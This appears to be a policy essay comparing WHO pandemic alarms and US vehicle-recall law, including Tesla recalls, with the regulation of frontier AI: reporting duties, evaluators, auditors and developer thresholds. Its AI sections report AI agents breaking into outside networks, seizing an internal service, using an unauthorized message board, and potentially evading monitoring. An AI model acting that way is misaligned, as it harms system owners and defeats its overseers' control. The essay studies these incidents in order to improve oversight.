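WHO's next serious failure was a late alarm. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and it soon spread to neighbouring countries. WHO declared an emergency on August 8, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, reported in 2015 that WHO's delay had been unjustifiable.

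For Covid-19, the delay was about a week. The Emergency Committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split over whether to recommend a declaration. WHO declared an emergency on January 30, when 18 countries outside China had cases. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have acted at the first meeting. It also found that many governments did little in February, so an earlier declaration might not have changed much.

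There is little direct evidence that the criticism of 2009 caused these delays. Officials who had been accused of inventing a pandemic did have a motive to be more careful next time, and the Council of Europe's assembly had warned that lost trust might be disastrous in a worse outbreak. But in internal WHO documents from 2014, obtained by the Associated Press, officials worried that declaring an Ebola emergency might anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Those worries could explain the delay even if the criticism of 2009 had no effect. WHO also declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, so it was still willing to use the power in some cases, although a declaration about a long-known disease carried less risk of embarrassment.

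The reaction to 2009 may have contributed to the Ebola delay, but nobody has shown that it did. Its connection to 2020 is weaker still. WHO had a different Director-General by then, and committee members who opposed a declaration cited the small number of cases abroad.

### Levels of alarm

The committee that hesitated in January 2020 also complained that WHO could only declare an emergency or not declare one, and it asked for an intermediate level. Stocking's panel had suggested the same after Ebola. With a graded response, officials could warn hospitals and laboratories on weaker evidence without implying that countries should prepare for the worst.

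WHO's pandemic alert scale had six phases in 2009, and Fineberg's committee found it needlessly complex because it had more stages than distinct responses. The committee suggested three phases: baseline, alert and pandemic. An extra level is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Otherwise officials spend time arguing about labels, and each change of level produces headlines that exaggerate the danger.

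The amendments that countries adopted in 2024 took effect for most of them in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. They add a "pandemic emergency", an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely among and within countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
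- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

This resolves much of the dispute over the 2009 definition, because wide spread alone is no longer enough. The words "at high risk" also mean the Director-General need not wait for hospitals to fill up. However, the new level is above the existing emergency, while the critics of 2014 and 2020 wanted one below it. The rules on temporary recommendations and access to medicines are also the same for both levels, so the new label is mainly a stronger signal.

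Two smaller amendments do more to address late alarms. Governments must now use the Annex 2 questions to assess any cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. If a country refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now tell other countries what it knows. The previous wording was "may".

The amendments also address secrecy by requiring the Director-General to give countries the committee's membership and views, along with the evidence for any recommendations, and then make them public. WHO had already begun naming members and summarizing their interests after 2009. Fineberg's committee had wanted more, including a trial period in which the public could comment on new members' ties.

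### Judging an alarm afterwards

When an outbreak fades after an alarm, observers usually can't tell whether there was never much danger or the response worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that WHO sounds 20 alarms, each with a 20% chance that a deadly pandemic is coming, and that early action stops three-quarters of those pandemics. On average, 16 alarms are false, three lead to action that prevents a pandemic, and one is followed by a pandemic anyway. The public sees 19 outbreaks that came to little and one that WHO failed to stop. Calling any one of the 19 a false alarm would be right 84% of the time. But if each pandemic would have killed 100,000 people, sounding the alarms saved 300,000 lives.

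The outcome of one alarm is therefore poor evidence about the decision to sound it. Likewise, the absence of a major attack after the June order against Fable 5 doesn't show whether the order prevented one. Fineberg's committee argued that critics could fairly judge WHO only on what it knew at the time. That is the right standard, but officials can use it as an excuse if nobody recorded what they knew. If an authority records its estimate of the danger when it acts, and what evidence would change its mind, later reviewers can check its judgment. Over many alarms, they can see whether about a fifth of the events it rated as 20% likely to be dangerous turned out to be so.

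By this standard the 2009 declaration was reasonable, but it did not prevent a worse pandemic. WHO gave up within days on containing the virus, and vaccine came late. Chan credited "pure good luck", and Fineberg's committee concluded that the virus itself had largely determined the consequences.

### Risks on both sides

The argument over 2009 reflects an older one about the precautionary principle, which in its strong form tells governments to act against a possible serious harm even when the evidence is speculative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against it in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because precautions create risks of their own. A principle that forbids taking risks therefore rules out acting, doing nothing and everything in between. He argues that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some dangers, usually vivid or recent ones, and overlook others.

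The 2009 vaccination campaign is an example. Leaving people unvaccinated against a new virus was risky, but Swedish and Finnish researchers later linked one of the vaccines, Pandemrix, to narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. A government following the strong principle would have had to forbid both using the vaccine and going without it.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that few of them hold the version Sunstein attacks. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepts this weaker version but thinks it has little content. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a stronger version that requires precautions to be proportionate. A measure fails his test if it creates a threat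 that the same principle would require governments to prevent. A rare side effect would not rule out vaccination against a virus that might kill millions, but it could rule out vaccinating children against one already known to be mild.

Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he would give special weight to avoiding the worst outcome, while still counting the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates. His position is therefore closer to his critics' than it first appears, but they would still disagree about which threats qualify for the exception. In April 2009, with 59 reported deaths and no reliable count of infections, experts could reasonably have disagreed about whether the new virus qualified.

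## Vehicle recalls: a defect law that can act without a crash

WHO had to judge the 2009 influenza virus before anyone knew how deadly it was. American vehicle regulators usually deal with better-understood dangers, such as a steering part that snaps, and the law lets them act before anyone is hurt. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars over a software feature that had caused no known crash. But when the danger was drivers not paying attention, a recall came only after years of crashes, some of them fatal.

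### What counts as an unreasonable risk

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to tell owners about any defect that relates to safety. Since 1974 they have also generally had to repair it free of charge. A defect relates to safety if it exposes the public to an "unreasonable risk of accidents", or an unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The Act doesn't specify how many parts must fail, or how much harm the failures must do, before a defect qualifies. General Motors (GM) fought the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the Act, over both questions in the 1970s. The cases went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

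The first case concerned wheels that broke on pickup trucks from the early 1960s. The government had 160 owners' sworn statements, which reported 436 failures among about 810,000 wheels, or one in 1,900. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that a vehicle has a defect if a "significant" number of failures occur in normal operation. The court defined "significant" as any number that is more than trivial, judged by the part's failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to prove why it failed.

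GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks. The court ruled that a manufacturer must allow for misuse it can reasonably foresee, but that it could defend itself by proving that owners had abused the wheels in ways nobody would expect. The court sent the case back for a trial on that point. Both sides agreed that a broken wheel was dangerous, so the court did not decide how much harm the government had to show.

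That question arose over the Pitman arm, a part that helps carry the steering wheel's movement to the front wheels. On 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs it could snap and leave the driver unable to steer. GM had sold 26,424 replacements, about six times as many as for the neighbouring model years. But the cars had been driven roughly 24 billion miles, and NHTSA knew of no injury or death from a broken arm. GM argued that the arms broke only at parking speeds. Its expert predicted two more injuries over the cars' remaining life and a less than 1% chance of a death.

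In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government anyway. It relied on three undisputed facts: the unusual number of replacements, the failures on the road, and the loss of control that followed a failure. Judge Harold Leventhal, dissenting in part, would have presumed that the defect was dangerous but let GM try to prove otherwise. He thought its existing proof was poor, because GM's expert had estimated the accident rate from 64 confirmed failures when replacement sales suggested thousands. Leventhal's approach seems better for less obvious dangers, because it gives the company a reason to collect good data and a way to win if the data are reassuring.

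Later that year, in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit decided a case about carburetors that leaked fuel and had caused at least 665 reported engine fires. GM predicted at most three more injuries. The judges wrote that the Act exists to prevent serious injuries from established defects "before they occur". They also noted that about seven years earlier NHTSA had decided against ordering a notice, largely because GM had supplied information predicting that failures would fall sharply. The prediction proved badly wrong. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator had relied on a reassuring forecast from the company it regulated.

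So the government doesn't have to show injuries, but in all three cases it could point to parts that had broken hundreds or thousands of times. Software raises a harder problem, because it can be dangerous while working as its designers intended.

### The rolling stop

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta was a driver-assistance system that some owners were testing on public roads. In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" function, which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), it worked only if:

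- the driver had enabled it;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph;
- the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met with NHTSA about the function on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on January 20 to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the function. It planned to send the fix over the air in early February, so owners would only have to install an update.

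Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). CBS News' *Tesla Recall* quotes NHTSA's position that the Act also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Musk may have been right that the danger was small. The agency's letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), does not estimate the danger and states only that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash.

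Even a small risk would have justified the recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each car made one rolling stop a day and one in 10 million of these caused a crash. The 53,822 cars would make almost 20 million rolling stops a year and cause about two crashes. Fifteen months without a known crash could not rule out a risk that small, especially since Tesla had first released the feature to a limited group. Removing it required a software update and a few seconds of each driver's time at intersections. In the rule p × e × L > C, the cost C was so low that even weak evidence of danger would justify the recall.

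Drivers were already supposed to stop, so NHTSA didn't have to defend an estimate like this. Rolling through stop signs is common but largely illegal, as Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* points out. Breaking a traffic rule is not automatically an unreasonable risk under the Act, and Tesla might have argued that its seven conditions made the manoeuvre safe. It recalled the cars instead, so no court decided the point.

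NHTSA relied on traffic law more openly a year later, when Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta. Fortune (2023) reported that the software might drive straight from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely. NHTSA had found the problem in its own tests, and it based its finding of unreasonable risk on "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws", according to Michigan Public (2023). Tesla told the agency it knew of no deaths or injuries.

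### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

Autopilot, an earlier Tesla system, can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it constantly. On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation after a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* describes how staff later widened the inquiry to examine whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising it.

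Traffic law requires drivers to pay attention, but it doesn't specify how much a car must do to keep them attentive, so NHTSA had to infer the danger from crash records, which were often ambiguous. Of the 956 crashes it reviewed, NHTSA set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 131 because the evidence was indeterminate, and 81 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. In 211 crashes, it found that the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. At least 13 crashes in the investigation were fatal.

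NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about its concerns on October 16, 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla filed a recall on December 12, almost 28 months after the investigation opened. The recall covered more than 2 million vehicles, nearly all the Teslas on American roads, as Gavin reported for Quartz. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", according to The Washington Times (2024). "Foreseeable" matters because, under the 1975 wheels ruling, a manufacturer can't blame owners for misuse it should have expected.

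The remedy was also harder to check. Tesla's update to Autopilot was supposed to make drivers more attentive, which is harder to test than whether a car stops at a stop sign. The Washington Times reported that NHTSA had received more than 20 reports of crashes with Autopilot engaged since the update. With 2 million cars on the road, that number alone doesn't show that the update failed. NHTSA opened a new inquiry and asked Tesla for data comparing cars with and without the update.

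### Precursors that the reports leave out

Larger vehicle makers must file quarterly early-warning reports with NHTSA under rules that followed a 2000 law. The reports list claims of death and injury and count property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and reports from field staff, sorted by the part of the vehicle involved. A sudden rise in steering complaints might reveal a defect before anyone died.

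These reports can miss a feature that works as designed and drivers like. Tesla knew of no warranty claims or field reports about the rolling stop, so the early-warning data would have contained little about it. The people it endangered were mostly outside the car and had no reason to know that software was responsible.

The second source is a standing order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021 on crashes involving automation. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025. It distinguishes driver assistance such as Autopilot, which a person must supervise, from automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions.

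| Event | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, someone taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Crash with none of these, but a vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Most other crashes with property damage | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
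| Dangerous behaviour with no impact | No report | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began, so a company can't avoid reporting because the software switched itself off just before impact. The duty to report starts when the company learns of an alleged crash, even if it hasn't verified that the crash happened. California's SB 53 gives AI developers much more discretion to decide that an event doesn't count.

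The reports have prompted investigations, including one that NHTSA opened in October 2024 into crashes in which Full Self-Driving had encountered glare, fog or other poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles under investigation at about 2.4 million.

However, the order does not cover near-misses. If a car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear, nobody has to report it. NHTSA can still investigate such events when it learns of them from drivers, videos or its own tests. The 2025 amendments also relaxed the order, which in its 2021 version required some reports within 24 hours (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies develop faster and "spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner,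 *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

### Why most recalls are voluntary

NHTSA must hear a manufacturer's views before it orders a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government has to sue and prove its case to a judge, who considers the evidence afresh. The manufacturer risks a fine if it loses, unless a court has suspended the order in the meantime. Anthropic had no comparable protection in June 2026.

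This protection can take years to arrive. NHTSA's predecessor began investigating GM's wheels in 1968, and in 1975 the appeals court sent the case back for more hearings. By the time the court ruled on the Cadillacs, most of them were off the road. Since 1974 the government has been able to order a provisional warning to owners while a case continues, but the company doesn't have to pay for repairs until the case ends.

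Both sides therefore have good reason to settle. The Act gives the manufacturer the initial responsibility for identifying safety defects, so a recall is called voluntary if the company acts before NHTSA orders it to. Tesla recorded its rolling-stop decision as "voluntarily made", one day after its second meeting with the regulator. In 2023 NHTSA said Tesla was acting "as required by law and after discussions" with the agency, while Fortune wrote that regulators had pressured the company.

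Private settlements can also be too lenient. In 1969 GM offered to replace the wheels on about 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies, and the government accepted. That left out some 150,000 ordinary trucks with the same wheels. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others sued, and a judge told the agency to continue investigating. It then found 98 failures on the ordinary trucks and ordered GM to notify their owners. Without the lawsuit, the agency might never have issued that order, which led to the 1975 ruling.

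### Rules that exist before the harm

NHTSA could object to the rolling stop without waiting for someone to be hurt because traffic law already required drivers to stop, and the Safety Act made the manufacturer responsible for a car designed not to. To act as early on an AI model, a regulator would need a rule against the behaviour and a law that makes the developer correct it.

Rules of the first kind already cover some AI behaviour. Automated cars have to obey traffic law. US law restricts calls that use artificial voices without the recipient's consent, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. California prohibits passing a bot off as a person to sell something or influence a vote, and the EU AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines unless this is obvious. An inspector could test for violations of most of these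 rules before anyone lost money or was hurt.

Breaking into someone else's computer is also illegal, even if the intruder does no damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, but computer crime laws generally depend on intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. The United States has no general defect law for AI that would hold the developer responsible regardless of intent, though the EU's power to recall a model comes closer.

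No settled rule covers other worrying behaviour. No law specifies which security questions a model must refuse, so Anthropic and the government had to argue about how dangerous Amazon's finding was. No general rule forbids an agent from falsifying its records or taking control of the system containing it, and SB 53 at most requires the developer to report such behaviour. Legislators could write simpler prohibitions, such as a ban on agents entering outside systems without permission or altering their own logs, and require developers to fix any model that breaks them in testing.

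Such rules would not cover every important danger. The rolling stop was probably much less dangerous than Autopilot's weak controls, yet Tesla agreed to remove it ten days after its first recorded meeting with NHTSA. A regulator that acts only on clear violations will deal quickly with the problems that are easiest to define. It would still need a way to investigate dangers like driver inattention, which nobody has captured in a simple rule.

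## Whether acting on warnings discourages developers from looking for them

NHTSA found faults in Tesla's Full Self-Driving by testing the cars itself. An AI regulator can rarely test a model before its release, so most of its warnings come from the developer's own tests and logs. If a bad result leads to restrictions, the developer has a reason to test less, and the regulator may receive fewer early warnings as a result.

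### What a finding costs the developer

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a new model for a dangerous ability. In this invented example, the test costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding a hazard, which the developer would have to report. The resulting restrictions would cost the developer $300 million. Testing therefore costs $35 million on average (5 + 0.1 × 300).

If the developer doesn't look, the model still has the hazard 10% of the time, and somebody else may expose it. Let q be the chance that outsiders expose an unreported hazard. Let F be everything the developer then has to bear for having missed it, including restrictions, fines and lawsuits. Not looking costs 0.1 × q × F on average, so looking pays only if F is more than $35 million divided by 0.1q. The table shows how large F must be:

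| Cost of restrictions after a self-report | Outsiders expose 20% of hazards | Outsiders expose 80% of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.75 billion | $438 million |
| $50 million | $500 million | $125 million |

Making exposure more likely and treating developers who self-report more leniently would each cut the necessary penalty by more than 70%, and doing both would cut it by 93%. Paying for the test would only lower the penalty from $1.75 billion to $1.5 billion. Fines alone are unlikely to be enough. California's SB 53, for example, caps them at $1 million per violation.

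The example leaves out reasons to look that don't involve regulators. Developers want their products to work, and an undetected hazard can hurt them too, as when OpenAI's agents attacked its own network. The example also leaves out the cost of delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

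The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) studied the same problem for consumer products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They modelled firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Buyers distrust silence, but they can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or never looked, so it loses only some of its sales.

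Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product earns $100 million if a test shows it to be safe and $20 million if the test shows it to be dangerous, and that the two results are equally likely. Under mandatory disclosure, an untested product earns $50 million and a tested one earns $60 million on average, so the test is worth $10 million to the firm. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that reports no result earns $45 million, because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad one. A firm that tests earns $100 million if the result is good and $45 million if it hides a bad result. That averages $72.5 million, so the test is worth $27.5 million. If the test costs $20 million, the firm will run it only when it is free to hide the result.

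Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. But the voluntary rule is a poor choice for an authority that wants to act on warnings, because the extra testing adds only favorable results to the public record. Unfavorable results help only if the firm quietly fixes the problems it found.

They add that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if a government could perfectly control how much testing firms did. In practice, regulators can require only the tests they think of. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Similarly, a developer that has to run one specified hacking test may have a good reason not to try a harder one.

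Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds evidence in cyber insurance that companies bury the results of investigations to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. None of these works measures how much testing AI developers have avoided.

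It is clearer that developers miss many warning signs than that regulation discourages them from looking. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its disclosed cases, and that Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents. The reason may be cost or error rather than a wish to avoid bad news, but a rule that penalizes findings gives developers no reason to close such gaps.

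### Protecting people who report

Since 1975 American aviation has protected people who report safety problems, including their own mistakes. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA chose NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the system. NASA removes details that would identify the reporter, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, though accidents and crimes are excluded.

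The system has received more than 2 million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting in nine American industries. Wei and Heim credit the system's success to this protection, NASA's separation from the regulator, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

NASA also runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Protecting people who report problems also does nothing to make officials respond. The aviation system was operating throughout the years when helicopters and airliners were passing too close together near Reagan National Airport.

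AI developers would be harder to protect than pilots, who mainly fear punishment that the FAA can waive. Developers are more worried about restrictions on their models, and no responsible authority can promise not to restrict a dangerous model. In the example, waiving every fine for a self-reported hazard would not reduce the $300 million cost. The authority could instead promise time for a repair, or a restriction limited to the dangerous function, which might reduce the cost to $50 million. A graded response therefore encourages testing as well as avoiding overreaction.

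Kolt and colleagues propose shielding companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests exempting a developer from some mandatory requirements if it tests enough before release and publishes a summary of the results. This would reward the developer for looking for hazards, whether or not it finds any. Any such protection should probably end once outsiders have found the hazard, or a company could stay silent until it was about to be caught and then claim immunity.

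Anonymity also protects AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that develop frontier models. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to identify the developer from the tests a report describes.

The aviation system fits a developer's employees better, because they can lose their jobs and can't be blamed for company policy. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees would have known in advance what they could safely disclose, and to whom, if they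 had had a protected channel outside the company.

### Voluntary and mandatory reports

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to keep most near-misses out of mandatory reporting. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would have to file the reports. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it distinguishes a formal report to the government, which a defined event triggers, from the continuous exchange of findings among people who trust each other. It argues that:

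- voluntary exchange generally suits near-misses and precursors better;
- broad reporting duties would bury serious cases under trivial ones;
- companies will share less if sharing a finding can itself create a duty to report it;
- deadlines should leave time for proper analysis.

The June order against Fable 5 gives some support to the third argument. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, and Anthropic lost its best product a day after Amazon called the government about a flaw in it. A developer that expects this outcome may hesitate to let another company test its models.

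Since March 2025, the Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, though its brief doesn't describe any. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments, so public authorities have no right to what members tell each other. The brief appeared on May 12, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorized message board. Under a purely voluntary system, OpenAI would not have had to tell anyone about this.

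Wei and Heim's evidence from nine industries, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals, dams and healthcare, partly supports the Forum's position. Mandatory reports usually concern serious harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. Few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people report less when they fear punishment. The volume of near-misses is also a problem, since one healthcare estimate put them at up to 300 times the number of harmful events.

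But some mandates have worked. Wei and Heim cite research finding that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. Some of the laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. In the nuclear industry, the NRC's precursor programme depends on reports that plant operators must file.

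Nuclear operators can hardly avoid noticing an emergency shutdown, so a duty to report one doesn't discourage them from looking. The same is true of some AI events. An outage of an internal service led OpenAI to discover on July 5 that agents had seized the service, and a duty to report such events would not have prevented the outage. But OpenAI learned of the June 27 scanning from a monitoring tool, and a developer that wanted fewer reports could make such a tool less sensitive or use it on fewer runs.

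This suggests that developers should have to report events that are hard to overlook, such as an agent taking control of a system or being caught after entering an outsider's network. For hazards that only testing or monitoring would reveal, the law should require a minimum of both and treat honest findings leniently. Protected voluntary reports could cover the rest.

Voluntary reports can't tell a regulator how often a problem occurs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions, and it records the miles driven, so anyone can calculate a collision rate. When Abraham and colleagues used media reports instead, they could not determine the risk without expert judgment, even after correcting statistically for delay, use and publicity.

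### Who tests the developer

Outside testers could find hazards that a developer would rather not look for. In the opening example, they might raise the chance that a hazard comes to light from 20% to 80%. They can do this only if they get enough access and don't depend on the developer's goodwill.

Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't have to please a paying client. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, while the US government's CAISI has substantially less, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). But developers take part voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, so it lacks the separation from the regulator that helps people trust NASA. A developer could reasonably fear that inviting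 CAISI in would lead to another order.

**Embedded evaluators** are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to admit them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon did the same. The best argument for them is that dangerous behaviour can appear long before a model is ready for sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants to do this work itself, but its argument is sound here because one of the models was never meant for release.

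The first arrangements vary a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

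OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, weeks after both had endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports but does redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose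 whether it made major redactions. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a report could reveal trade secrets or explain how to defeat a safeguard. An evaluator could send the full version to a public authority, which could then at least check the redactions.

**Accredited auditors** would check a company's claims against an agreed standard, as financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI, define four levels of assurance:

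| Level | How auditors work | What they would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months, relying mostly on evidence they gather themselves | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years of continuous access to all relevant activity | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
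| 4 | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They consider the third level very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible. The audit costs are rough estimates, but even the highest is much smaller than the $300 million cost of the restriction in the example, so a developer's main reason to avoid an audit is what the auditor might find.

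An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" of the kind seen in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers could pay auditors instead, or a regulator could pay them from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they do recommend a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If the regulator also assigned the auditors, companies could not shop around for a lenient one.

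These measures work poorly if developers can refuse them. If an embedded evaluator must report serious findings to an authority that can restrict the model, admitting the evaluator becomes as risky for the developer as running the test in the first example. Developers who grant access voluntarily may then withdraw it once the findings become serious. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators will achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

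### Thresholds that companies write

Leading developers already have their own capability thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A public authority could save time by adopting these as triggers, since the developers know their models best and have publicly accepted the thresholds.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes report that its model has crossed a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1 it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the full hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers.

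The designation imposed real limits, but OpenAI chose them, and they still allowed it to sell the model. OpenAI may have found it easier to declare the threshold crossed because it could bear the consequences. An impressive hacking ability can also be good publicity. If a law had automatically suspended any model rated Critical, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to test less thoroughly or interpret the results more leniently. Thresholds that developers now apply candidly might therefore become less reliable if the government imposed heavy penalties for crossing them.

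A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible because a pause by one careful company might only help its less careful rivals, but the promise to pause no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

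Banking regulators rely on figures that banks calculate, but the regulators define the ratios and set the consequences of breaching them. An authority could treat AI thresholds similarly. It could adopt a developer's definition as it stood on a given date and require the developer to give notice and reasons before loosening it. Someone other than the developer could repeat the most important measurements. A developer's declaration that it had reached a threshold could open an inquiry instead of automatically leading to a suspension, so that developers would risk less by being candid.

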